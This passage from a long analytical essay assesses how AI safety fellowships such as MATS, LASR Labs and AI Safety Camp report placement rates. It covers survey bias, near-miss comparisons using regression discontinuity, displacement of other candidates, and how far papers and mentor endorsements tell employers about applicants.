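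BlueDot advertises the lowest rate but at least specifies a time, saying that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It does not define an impactful role or say how many graduates the figure covers. It is also unclear how this figure relates to the 36 percent from the 2022 course, which covers a longer period and includes people who may not have graduated. LASR takes a few people who are often close to being employable as researchers, while BlueDot teaches hundreds of beginners, so the advertised rates do not show that LASR is more than three times as good at getting people into the field.

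### The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project with a mentor for a few weeks. Its organizers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024), which used a survey and a search of participants' careers.

Only 24 of 249 participants replied to the survey, and 17 of those 24 (71 percent) either worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. Because the outcomes of the other 225 are unknown, the true share among all participants could be anything from 7 to 97 percent. The 71 percent is also not really a placement rate, because it counts side projects as well as jobs.

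Arb therefore looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It chose these camps because all three took place online in a similar format, and long enough ago for later careers to be visible. About half of the 101 had published something on AI or AI safety. Twenty-one had published only after the camp, not counting the camp project or work that followed from it. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people who had plausibly changed direction.

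Using two methods, Arb Research made four estimates of how often the camp turned someone into a safety researcher, and the highest is thirteen times the lowest. Of the 101 people, 21 had new publications (20.8 percent) and eight plausibly changed direction (7.9 percent). In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (16.7 percent) called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. If none of the people who didn't respond had been converted, the rate would be four in 249, or 1.6 percent. Arb considered 7.9 percent the most reasonable estimate and settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent. With annual budgets between $60,000 and $300,000, and about 100 participants, that implies a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 for each new researcher.

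Searching for publications avoids non-response, but it measures publication rather than employment. It misses an alumnus who advises a government department or maintains software for a safety team and never publishes. It can also include people who publish on AI but do no safety work.

The assessment was not fully independent. The camp's organizers paid for it, two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and both the directors and the organizers could comment before publication. Arb disclosed all of this. It also quoted the organizers' list of jobs that alumni later got, which includes two founders of Arb. The list counts positions, such as "1 job+4 scholars+2 interns" at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research center in Oxford, but not the people who held them. Someone who interned at one organization and then took a job at another could therefore appear twice.

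Despite these ties, Arb's report is more useful than most of what programs publish about themselves, mainly because it includes low estimates as well as high ones. A skeptical reader can calculate a different rate from its raw counts, which isn't possible with LASR's 90 percent figure.

### What the rates count

The most basic problem, which affects every method, is deciding what counts as working in AI safety. One alumnus in the 2024 MATS survey described their current work as a postdoctoral job on "non-alignment topics" and said they still thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. A third was doing a project at AI Safety Camp and had just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere. Depending on how strictly placement is defined, all three might count as placed,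 or only the PhD student.

People who work at frontier labs but not on safety are harder to classify. Clay estimated that they made up 4.5 percent of his dataset, or about 30 people. Readers who think safety-minded staff improve a company from within may want to count them as successes, while those who think such staff speed up dangerous technology may want to subtract them. Readers could still disagree even if they knew what all 30 did at work, so the best a program can do is report them separately.

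LASR's examples also include destinations outside research, such as the European Union's AI Act office and Coefficient Giving, a funder. Both are reasonable places for someone who wants to reduce risks from AI. As evidence that a fellow's paper persuaded an employer to hire them as a researcher, though, a job making grants is much weaker than a job at Apollo.

Time since graduation also affects the rate. Suppose that 60 percent of fellows have a safety job six months after finishing and 80 percent have one after two years. A program with 70 older alumni and 30 recent ones would report a rate of 74 percent. A program with 30 older alumni and 70 recent ones would report 66 percent, although its fellows did equally well. A fast-growing program will therefore tend to look worse than a stable one if it counts everybody, and may look better if it leaves out the latest cohorts. Programs could avoid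 this by recording each fellow's position at a fixed time, say 18 months after the program ends.

Even then, the rate would describe an earlier version of the program. The fellows in the 2024 MATS survey had finished by the end of 2023, when MATS was much smaller and safety organizations were hiring in a different market. Someone deciding whether to apply in December 2026 would want to know what happened to last summer's fellows, but it is too early to know.

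Many people also take part in more than one program. Of the 647 people in Clay's dataset, 139 (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship before or after the one he was looking at. His totals for the nine programs add up to 665, 18 more than the number of people, presumably because some appear under two programs. If someone takes part in ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, then goes to MATS and then joins a safety organization, both programs can truthfully list that job as a placement. If two programs each list ten placements and four of those people attended both, the programs have placed 16 people between them, not 20.

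A second fellowship can count as a placement for the first. In Clay's data, 17 of the 84 ERA fellows went on to another fellowship, and any who were surveyed during it could accurately say they were working on AI safety. At most, if all 17 were surveyed then, this would add 20 percentage points to ERA's rate. The effect is probably smaller at MATS, where 15 of 218 people did another fellowship afterwards.

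In its 2025 survey, MATS assigned each alumnus to their latest cohort, so a person who did both the main program and an extension is counted only once in the MATS data. This leaves some very small groups. The spring 2024 extension had 36 fellows, but its row contains only four people. According to the table, all four are at a safety organization and all four are at a frontier lab, but readers can infer little from this about the other 32 fellows.

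### An audit of 17 programs

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety and with no stake in the programs, examined what 17 of them publish about their own results. They included MATS, LASR Labs, SPAR, the Anthropic Fellows Program and some introductory courses. She used AI to find the claims and checked every figure against the live page.

Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and two printed caveats next to their headline figure. One published the full cost of each successful outcome. None had set its measures of success before a cohort started or published results for a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place.

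Fixing the measures in advance matters because a program that has already seen its data can choose the definition that makes it look best. For the hypothetical group of 100 alumni described earlier, a program could truthfully report either 50 or 80 percent. Even honest staff might do this, because one definition can seem more natural than another once they have seen the results.

Thomas-Walters also noticed that programs tended to publish their strongest claims in their least detailed documents. LASR's 90 percent figure appeared only in recruitment posts, and Talos's 70 percent figure only in its appeal for donations. Programs that publish full reports, such as MATS, gave more modest rates and discussed their limitations. Several organizations gave different figures for the same thing on different pages, which she attributed to updates rather than bad faith.

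She saw less rigor in programs with more money. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, was the only program in the audit that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot, which had raised $35 million, didn't explain how it got its 25 percent figure. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that this was a selection effect, because AI Safety Camp commissioned the assessment after its fundraising had mostly failed, and better-funded programs had less reason to do so. His explanation is plausible, but it would also mean that major funders don't make public evidence a condition of their grants.

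More importantly, Kidd said that Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and has never released them. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. An audit of public pages would miss these investigations, so it cannot show that nobody has checked whether the programs succeed.

Another participant objected that a funder choosing between grants needs different information from an evaluator who wants to know what a program changed. Kidd agreed that an independent assessment by a capable team would be preferable, but thought it would need people with a deep knowledge of AI safety, who are hard to hire. Judging whether a fellow's research reduces the risk from AI may require such people, but there is much less need for them in counting how many alumni have jobs, which mostly takes a list of names, a definition of what counts as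 a job, and time. The private evaluations may give Coefficient Giving good reasons to fund MATS, but nobody else can use them to check a placement rate.

Thomas-Walters's audit appears to misdate Clay's post. She dates it to January 2024 and remarks that, as far as she can tell, nobody has since taken up his question about how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. But Clay collected his data in the summer before he published and found 218 people from MATS, which had only about 157 alumni by the end of summer 2023. He must therefore have collected them in summer 2024 at the earliest, so the question has been open for less time than her date implies. The mistake does not affect her counts of what the programs publish.

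ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps and was not among the 17 programs audited, quickly responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. In it, ML4Good gives a response rate, tries to estimate outcomes for people who did not respond, and includes the full cost of each outcome. ML4Good says it chose its measures after the bootcamps but before sending out the alumni survey, so it could not have picked them to suit the survey answers, though staff may already have known how some participants were doing. The assessment has no comparison group yet, but ML4Good aims to include one for its next cohort.

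## Whether alumni would have reached the same jobs anyway

Some alumni who work in AI safety would have found such a job without a fellowship. Others would not have, but their employers would have hired somebody equally good instead. Alumni who displace another candidate in this way may change their own lives without leaving the field better staffed.

A placement rate can overstate a program's effect because it doesn't account for what would have happened without the program. Suppose that 80 of a program's 100 alumni work in AI safety, a placement rate of 80 percent. If 50 of the 80 would have found safety jobs anyway, the program changed 30 careers. If 20 of those 30 jobs would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, the field gained the work of ten people.

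Displacement is a particular problem for the audition model. If fellows' research mainly helps an employer choose between candidates, its value is only how much better the person hired is than the runner-up, and that difference may be small when the runner-up is also good.

### What alumni say would have happened

Programs have mostly relied on asking alumni whether they needed the program. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68 percent of the 72 respondents had published anything, so the 78 percent must be a share of a smaller group, presumably those who had. On a separate question about speed, 10 percent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

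This is weak evidence about jobs. Someone could honestly answer "possibly" about almost any project, and MATS combines the two answers, so readers can't tell how many people gave the stronger one. The question is also about a particular publication. The applicant who gave up Carnegie Mellon for MATS would probably have written something at Carnegie Mellon, but could still truthfully say that the MATS paper wouldn't exist without MATS. The survey did ask about hiring, and only 8 percent said the program had not helped them get through hiring rounds, but it could have helped people get jobs they would have gotten anyway.

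Alumni can only guess what jobs they would have reached without the program, however precise their answers, and those who enjoyed it may give it too much credit. MATS warns that alumni's accounts of its effect on them are subjective and "not a controlled estimate".

The most useful answers name an alternative. One alumnus said they would have spent more time learning to code. Another thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine learning job. A third said they probably would not have gone into technical research at all, and was unsure whether the change was for the better. Ryan Kidd of MATS has also quoted Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organization, who thinks something like Timaeus's agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later.

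In the survey, 30 percent of alumni also said they would have come to MATS for no stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, who audited the programs' published claims, thinks this may be the survey's most significant result. She argues that people keen enough to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but people might also offer to work unpaid because they have no other way in. The answer shows how much these alumni wanted the place, which is consistent with both explanations.

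### How a cut-off can supply a comparison group

Fellowships reject most of their applicants, and some of those only just miss. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing these near misses with the people who only just got in, using a method known as regression discontinuity. It works as follows:

1. Every applicant gets a score, and the program admits everyone at or above a cut-off, say 70 out of 100.
2. The evaluator waits and then records the same outcome for everyone, such as whether they work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
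3. The evaluator plots the outcome against the score and fits one line to the people below 70 and another to the people above it. Both lines will probably slope upward, since stronger applicants tend to do better with or without the program.
4. The evaluator compares the lines where they meet the cut-off. If the lower line reaches 46 percent at a score of 70 and the upper line starts at 58 percent, the jump of 12 points is the estimated effect of admission.
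5. The evaluator checks that nothing else jumps at 70. If people just above the line had published far more papers before applying, someone may have nudged favored applicants over it.

In the same example, 66 percent of all admitted applicants and 30 percent of all rejected applicants might have safety jobs. That 36-point gap is three times the estimated 12-point effect of admission. If admission helps everyone about equally, the other 24 points are a selection effect.

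The method relies on people near the cut-off being much alike, which is more believable when scores are noisy. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, by safety researcher Lawrence Chan, includes relevant data from an anonymous senior researcher. The senior researcher listed 60 people they had met before 2021 who were junior at the time and already wanted to work on safety. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at that first meeting, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since.

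The average rating rose by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so the researcher had not been too generous or too harsh overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large when most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher did not take the numbers too seriously, because the early ratings were guesses made years later. What the researcher had learned by then may well have made those guesses too close to the later ratings, in which case the real first impressions were even less accurate.

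MATS's scores for its summer 2026 applicants were noisy too. The best test is among people who had already reached the mentors, and MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the result for the empirical track. In a random pair of one person ranked by some mentor and one ranked by none, the ranked person has the higher score about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A score like that can separate strong applicants from weak ones, but it does little to distinguish two people a point apart.

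### Two possible cut-offs at MATS

In the summer 2026 selection, the obvious cut-off for a regression discontinuity is the score that decided which applicants the mentors would consider. MATS says about the top 600 passed. Hundreds of applicants fell on each side, as the method requires, but those just above the line rarely got a place, so comparing them with those just below would mostly compare two groups of rejected applicants.

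For the empirical track, MATS divided its 1,683 applicants into fifths by score. The cut-off seems to have fallen in the second-highest fifth, where 58 percent of applicants reached the mentors and 8 percent were ranked by at least one. Those who reached the mentors therefore had about a one in seven chance of being ranked. Their chance of an offer was perhaps one in ten, because some of those ranked only made the waiting list. If a place at MATS raised someone's chance of a safety job by 20 percentage points, scoring just above the cut-off would raise it by only about two.

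MATS's own account is starker, but its data don't support it well. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the regular way. But those 14 scored an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the people MATS rejected for their scores averaged 1.78. The 14 therefore can't have been just above the cutoff, and may have advanced because they had also applied to another track. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* concludes that mentors almost never ranked people near the bottom of the group they considered, but its table shows that they ranked 19 percent of the lowest tenth and 30 percent of the third-lowest tenth.

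MATS made several exceptions to the cut-off, which may partly explain these odd figures. It let through 14 people who had missed the cut-off but were in the top tenth on a coding test, and mentors ranked five of them. It also let through 14 who had missed it but had trained with Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who runs his own selection process, and mentors ranked eight of those. Another 133 got through because a language model had recommended them to particular streams.

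An evaluator can allow for exceptions like these by dividing the jump in jobs at the cut-off by the jump in admissions, which economists call a "fuzzy" design. If people just above the line were 10 points more likely to get a place and 2 points more likely to get a safety job, the estimated effect of a place would be 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20 points. The division also multiplies the error by 10, so if the 2 could be off by 3 points in either direction, the 20 could be off by 30.

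The 63 people on the waiting list are a better comparison for the 126 who received offers, because mentors thought all of them worth ranking and the decision determined who got a place. But comparing the two groups as a whole would be misleading, because they had applied for different kinds of work. By MATS's counts for each track, 62 percent of the waiting list had chosen theory, compared with 29 percent of those with offers (applicants could choose several tracks). If theorists find it harder to get safety jobs than experimenters do, this comparison would make MATS look more effective than it is.

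The solution is to compare people within each stream, ideally the last person to get an offer with the first who did not. Anyone admitted from the waiting list because someone else declined should still count as part of the waiting-list group. Moving them would change the groups after the decision and might leave weaker applicants on the list.

Applicants who narrowly miss one program also go on to others. OpenAI's fellowship rejected the applicant who gave up Carnegie Mellon, so a study of that fellowship would put that person in the comparison group. If they then got a safety job after MATS, OpenAI's program would look less useful. A near-miss study therefore estimates what one program adds when the others exist. If every fellowship closed at once, the loss could be much larger.

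Rejection can also do harm. Chan knew a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar program turned them down. If some narrowly rejected applicants would have stayed in the field had they never applied, the rejection itself caused part of the gap between the two groups, and the evaluator would wrongly count that part as a benefit of the program.

### How many people a study would need

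Suppose an evaluator compares 100 fellows with 100 near misses, and about half of each group would have safety jobs without the program. The standard error of the difference in job rates, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or about 7 percentage points. By convention, the difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, from zero.

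But a program with a true effect of 14 points would reach that level only about half the time, since bad luck would pull the measured gap below 14 as often as good luck pushed it above. To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 20 points. Detecting an effect half that size requires four times as many people. The approximate number for each group is 3.92 divided by the square of the gap:

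| True gap in safety jobs | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 |
| 15 points | about 175 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |

With 126 offers and 63 people on the waiting list, MATS could reliably detect only a gap of about 22 percentage points from one cohort. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take nearly five cohorts of that size. Regression discontinuity needs more people than these simple comparisons, because it has to estimate a slope on each side of the cut-off and gives little or no weight to people far from it. At the cut-off that decided whom the mentors would consider, a 20-point effect shrinks to two points, and even a simple comparison would need nearly 10,000 people on each side to detect it.

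Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining data from several programs. That would give a better estimate of fellowships' average effect, though it could hide a useless program among good ones. The programs would also have to agree on what counts as a safety job, which they currently don't.

A small study could easily mislead people. If 75 percent of the 126 people with offers had safety jobs after 18 months, compared with 63 percent of the 63 on the waiting list, the gap would be 12 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2 to 26. That would be compatible with no effect and with a very large one, but a careless reader might conclude that MATS doesn't work because the result isn't significant. The study would still be worth publishing, since other programs could add their own numbers to it.

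### The argument over whether to run such a study

Kidd's main objection to judging MATS this way is that it aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not necessarily to find people who would never have entered. He had made a similar argument in reply to Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp. Kidd wrote that researchers take a long time to produce and often need an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors. He thought the realistic alternative to MATS was for junior researchers to move to a research hub and hope that a mentor would answer their emails.

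Thomas-Walters replied that speed is easier to study than conversion, because an evaluator can record how long each applicant took to get a first safety job. She is right, but the result depends heavily on when the evaluator looks. If fellows typically find safety jobs after 10 months and near misses after 24, a study at 18 months would accurately find a large effect, and one at 36 months might, just as accurately, find none. The study should follow people throughout and report how many months of safety work the program added.

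How much those months matter depends partly on how soon powerful AI arrives. Kidd expects AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, within a few years. If only the next three years of safety research matter, starting now rather than a year from now gives someone three years to contribute instead of two. The same head start is a small gain if the field has 30 years.

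Kidd also argues that the strongest applicants would take a better option, such as a full-time job at a safety organization, if they had one. Since they come to MATS, they presumably don't. This is a good reason to think MATS was their best choice at the time, but it doesn't show what they would have been doing a year later without it.

One participant in the discussion wanted stronger evidence than near misses and proposed that MATS admit one cohort partly at random. Kidd replied that mentors, who are volunteers, choose the fellows, and that MATS could lose mentors if it assigned them people they had not picked. He said the best mentors only want to work with the best applicants, and he considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. He added that the most important results, such as new organizations, usually take another six to 18 months to appear, and that MATS shouldn't waste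 a cohort when so little time may be left.

These objections to randomizing a whole cohort are serious, but they apply much less to Thomas-Walters's proposal. She would use decisions that mentors have already made, so no mentor would have to take an unwanted fellow and no cohort would be weaker. She pointed out that this is also why a shortage of time favors her design. A small lottery might even be compatible with the mentors' right to choose, since a mentor who couldn't decide between two applicants for the last place could let MATS toss a coin.

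The person who proposed the lottery worried that a program could analyze its past admissions decisions privately and publish the results only if they were good. Thomas-Walters would have evaluators publicly register their definitions and methods before seeing any data, and would keep whoever classifies people's jobs from knowing which applicants got in. Programs would also need new consent from past applicants or another legal basis, because applicants gave their information for a selection decision, not for a study of their careers.

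Someone who works on ML4Good's bootcamps raised a harder objection. They expect the top three participants in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. A near-miss study would compare the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth, and would have no comparable rejected applicants for the top three. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make the most difference to people near the cut-off.

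She may be right about how many careers a program changes and still be wrong about its value. Suppose a star does ten units of useful work a year, and a program brings them into the field six months sooner, which adds five units. Someone near the cut-off does one unit a year, and the program raises their chance of a five-year career in safety by 20 percentage points, which adds one unit on average. The program then adds more work by admitting the star, even though the star would have entered the field without it.

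Whether a near-miss study leaves out the stars also depends on whether selectors can recognize them. The ML4Good commenter could not remember anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of an intake who was later among the best. But the researcher in Chan's post had badly underrated at least one of the two people who later looked best. If selectors often make that mistake, some future stars will be just above and just below the cut-off, and a study could in principle capture them. It would need a very large sample, though, since one exceptional person on either side could change the result. A near-miss study is better suited to measuring whether a typical fellow gets a job than to estimating the value of a whole program.

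### Studies of other research programs

Economists have already used rejected applicants to study scientific training and grants. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) examined all applications for these grants from 1980 to 2000, successful and unsuccessful. (The NIH, or National Institutes of Health, is the main American funder of medical research.) They found with both ordinary regression and regression discontinuity that a grant led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a 20 percent increase over the roughly five papers the researchers would have published without it.

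That result is useful for fellowships because a list of grant holders' publications would have made the grant's effect look much larger. Each person would have had about six papers on the list, of which the grant accounted for one. A list of alumni jobs has the same problem, since it doesn't separate out the jobs alumni would have gotten without the fellowship.

An older NIH program looks more like a safety fellowship. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 young doctors who applied to train in research at the NIH between 1965 and 1975. It compared those who attended with similar applicants who passed the first screening but did not get a place. Those who attended were twice as likely to choose research, and later published more and won more grants.

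This effect is much larger than Jacob and Lefgren's, but the comparison is weaker. Azoulay and colleagues matched people on recorded characteristics, so promise that only the interviewers noticed could account for part of the difference. The equivalent at MATS would be to match fellows with similar people among the 804 who reached the mentors. The NIH also had more opportunity to change people's career plans, because a doctor who applied partly to avoid the war might well have gone back to treating patients, while most MATS applicants already want to work on AI safety.

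Near-miss studies of grants have also found lasting effects on careers. Thijs Bol and colleagues looked at the Veni grants that the Dutch research council awards to early-career scientists. According to *Inequality in science funding* (2018), people who had narrowly won one between 2000 and 2008 were 50 percent more likely to be professors by 2018 than those who had narrowly missed. If 20 percent of the near misses became professors, for instance, 30 percent of the narrow winners did. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* reports a related pattern across several funders and countries, in which early winners are more likely to win funding again. (RoRI is the Research on Research Institute.)

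Bol's result is encouraging for fellowships if a small early advantage can grow into a career, but less so for the grants themselves. Academic posts are limited, so applicants who narrowly won grants may have taken professorships that would otherwise have gone to those who narrowly missed. Bol suggested that funders encourage the near misses to apply again, which would make sense if some talented people had stopped trying.

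Not every study finds an effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared Russian medical researchers who won a presidential grant with rejected applicants. After the competition, the winners' publications and citations increased no more than those of the rejected applicants. Among researchers who could go on to a higher doctorate, winners were no more likely to have defended one. The author combined these data with studies from four other countries and found a small apparent benefit, but attributed it to young scientists who already published a lot and were continuing to develop, not to the money.

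Some fellowships therefore probably change careers, but the size of the effect in one program is a poor guide to its size in another. Jacob and Lefgren waited five years for results, and Bol waited about ten to 18. Safety fellowships could learn much sooner which first jobs their alumni took, but not whether they stayed in them.

### Who else would have filled the job

None of these designs measures displacement. An evaluator who shows that a fellow would not have been hired without MATS still has to find out whom, if anyone, the employer would have hired instead.

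Junior candidates are plentiful. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in AI safety, expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Kidd has estimated that the entire field has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. On these figures, one year's graduates would equal at least half of the existing workforce. The true number of new candidates is lower, because some people do two fellowships in a year and others return to a degree or an earlier job. But if even 1,000 of them wanted new posts in safety, the field would have to grow by a quarter or more in one year to employ them all.

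Żurek thinks the field has a greater shortage of experienced researchers who can supervise, senior managers and grantmakers than of junior researchers. If an organization can supervise only two new people, it will hire two however many good candidates apply. A fellowship can help it hire two better people than it otherwise would have, but it won't increase the number of hires. Kidd's own view that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows gives this argument some support.

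Displacement can also make a near-miss study overstate the program's effect. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses compete for 100 jobs. Each group would get 50 jobs without the program, but employers hire 60 fellows and 40 near misses because of it. The study would find a gap of 20 percentage points, although the program raised the fellows' chances by only ten points and didn't change the number of people employed.

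In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested whether a program that helped educated young people in France find work did so at the expense of other job seekers. They randomly varied the share of eligible job seekers offered help in each of 235 local labor markets (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), then chose at random who in each market would get the offer. If the program merely redistributed jobs, people who got no offer should do worse in markets where many others got one than in markets where nobody did.

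Crépon and colleagues found that after eight months, job seekers assigned to the program were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But these gains did not last, and they seemed to come partly at the expense of people without help. This displacement was strongest where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers and where jobs were scarce. The program had very little net benefit. In an ordinary randomized trial within one city, the losses to people without help would have inflated the measured benefit.

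Junior safety researchers are also educated people competing for limited posts, so the French result is a good reason to take displacement seriously. But the French program helped people look for jobs, while a fellowship gives them months of research experience, which may make them more useful to whoever hires them. Alumni also create jobs. Marius Hobbhahn did not take anyone's place when he founded Apollo Research, and the people he hired filled posts that might not otherwise have existed, though some of the money and senior staff might have gone to another safety organization.

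The French experiment would be hard to repeat in AI safety because fellows from all over the world apply to many of the same employers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied, and who the other finalists were. This would take little effort, though managers may not want to admit that their new colleague was only slightly better than the next person. The closest evidence she found was from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 placements of people whom the employer had not otherwise been considering. This evidence is partial, because each employer may have had another good candidate in mind.

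### Why a proven effect would not settle the argument

Suppose that several programs pool their data and find that 75 percent of fellows have safety jobs after 18 months, compared with 60 percent of near misses, and that displacement accounts for none of the gap. That would be good evidence that admission helps people get jobs, but it would not show why.

The 15-point gap could arise because employers had no paper or reference by which to judge the near misses, or because the fellows had become better researchers. Regression discontinuity makes the groups comparable at selection, but the effect it measures includes everything that happens to the fellows afterwards. That includes having the program's name on their résumé, so the study wouldn't show whether their research contributed to the gap.

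The studies of scientists have the same limitation, except where they look at more than careers. Azoulay and colleagues found that the NIH program had a lasting influence on the direction of its trainees' research, and that the trainees seem to have picked up a distinct "translational" style there, which connects laboratory findings with the treatment of patients. A credential might help a doctor get a research job, but it wouldn't teach them a way of doing research, so this style is better evidence of training than the jobs they got.

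A safety program could look for something similar by giving fellows and applicants it narrowly rejected the same research task, then having people grade the results without knowing who wrote them. It would have to do this as soon as the fellowship ended. After 18 months, the fellows might do better only because more of them had spent the past year working beside experienced researchers, in jobs they could have got through signalling alone.

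## What employers learn from a fellow's research

Premise 2 of the audition model is that fellows' research helps them get hired. A paper seems to help a fellow get noticed by employers who don't know them, but the offer depends more on what a trusted contact saw the fellow do. Employers seldom describe the simplest version of the premise, in which they read a fellow's paper, like it and make an offer.

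### What employers say they want

The most detailed evidence comes from interviews that MATS held in late 2025. In those interviews, a trusted colleague's reference and having worked directly with the candidate each counted for more than publications.

MATS says safety organizations are short of supervisors. Some can afford another researcher but have nobody senior with time to guide one, so they look for people who can work alone almost immediately. A finished paper is poor evidence of this ability because a reader can't tell how often the mentor had to rescue the project. MATS also thinks the most essential skill may be "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. If the mentor chose the question, the paper shows little of the fellow's taste.

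References are also limited because referees praise nearly everyone. MATS quotes the complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Praise is more useful when it comes from a safety researcher whose standards the employer already knows. Some organizations therefore suggested that mentors give every departing fellow a structured evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

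Some also wanted the four-week work trials described earlier, and others wanted to watch candidates for longer than three months. Both requests are about judging people, and an employer who mainly wanted findings would be unlikely to ask for trials that produce fewer of them. These answers are good evidence of what the interviewees want from a hiring process. But MATS was asking about hiring, so they had little reason to mention any findings they had used, and their answers are weak evidence of what they think fellows' research is worth.

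Some jobs may require more than a paper or a reference. For roles that involve building safety methods into products, frontier labs mostly choose their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems. In policy work, MATS's interviewees valued direct government experience far more than projects completed in isolation, although MATS held fewer interviews in that area.

MATS has an interest in these conclusions because it offers fellows months of work with an established researcher who can then vouch for them, and it ends its report on the interviews by inviting donations. MATS also chose the organizations. One person conducted all the interviews and wrote the report, which MATS calls "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". Still, a report written only to promote MATS would probably have left out the requests for shorter and longer trials, since both imply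 that MATS's program is the wrong length for judging people.

In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of safety organizations, apparently the same ones Barnes wrote about, strongly urged job seekers to publish their work. This seems at first to contradict MATS. Employers need to know that an applicant can do the job, and 80,000 Hours calls working in public one of the best ways to show them.

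But the survey's advice was for people trying to enter the field, many of whom have no well-known mentor to recommend them but can publish on their own. The leaders also suggested much more than research papers, including blog posts, comments, videos and useful tools. 80,000 Hours doesn't report that they preferred published work to a reference, so they could consistently tell strangers to publish and then hire the candidate a colleague recommends.

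BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also fits both accounts. The hiring managers BlueDot spoke to wanted people who could lead work independently, and would accept either years of professional experience or "a few impressive projects" as a track record. A good fellowship paper could be one of those projects.

Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution that alumni need a strong piece of finished work, enough technical skill and references from people whom employers trust. He said that having MATS on a résumé without a great result at the end is "not going to be enough in many cases". If he is right, employers give little weight to admission alone. Premise 2 would then hold in a broader form, because the research helps fellows get jobs partly through the paper and partly through what the mentor can say about how they did it.

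### How much a paper or an endorsement tells an employer

An invented example shows how a mentor's endorsement could be better evidence than a paper, and why the paper might still be useful. Suppose 100 people apply for a research job and 20 of them would do it well. Of those 20, 16 have a paper and 14 have an endorsement. Of the other 80, 32 have a paper and 8 have an endorsement.

| Whom the employer considers | Applicants | Suitable | Chance that one picked at random is suitable |
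|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Those with a paper | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Those with an endorsement | 22 | 14 | 64% |

Employers learn more from an endorsement than from a paper. More suitable applicants have papers than endorsements, but papers are also much more common than endorsements among unsuitable applicants. How much an employer learns from each depends on how much more likely suitable applicants are to have it, which is twice as likely for a paper and seven times as likely for an endorsement. The odds that a random applicant is suitable are 1 to 4, or 20 percent. A paper raises them to 2 to 4, or 33 percent, and an endorsement raises them to 7 to 4, or 64 percent.

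Papers also save employers time. If assessing one applicant properly takes ten hours, assessing all 100 takes 1,000 hours. Assessing only those with papers takes 480 hours and misses four suitable people, while assessing only those with endorsements takes 220 hours and misses six. Selecting by papers therefore saves 520 hours of senior staff time, which is what these organizations lack most, and fellowship research provides this benefit even if nobody uses the findings.

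The time saved is small compared with the effort behind the papers, though. If each paper took four months to write, the 48 authors spent 192 months in total, while the 520 hours saved are about three months of work. The research could still be worthwhile as an audition, since the same papers can help several employers and a better hire may be valuable for years, but most of the value would have to come from better hires rather than the time saved.

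An employer can also use both kinds of evidence together. If having a paper and having an endorsement were unrelated within each group, about 78 percent of applicants with both would be suitable, compared with 37 percent of those with an endorsement and no paper. In that case Kidd would be right that alumni need both. In practice, a mentor probably endorses a fellow partly because the project went well, so an employer who already has the endorsement learns little more from the paper.

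These figures would change if papers became easier to write. Suppose that, with the help of AI tools, 95 percent of suitable applicants and 80 percent of the others had a paper. Only 23 percent of applicants with papers would be suitable, barely more than in the whole group. Endorsements can lose their value in the same way. If professors praised 90 percent of their suitable students and 70 percent of the rest, 24 percent of the praised students would be suitable.

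### What MATS's records show about plans, tests and ratings

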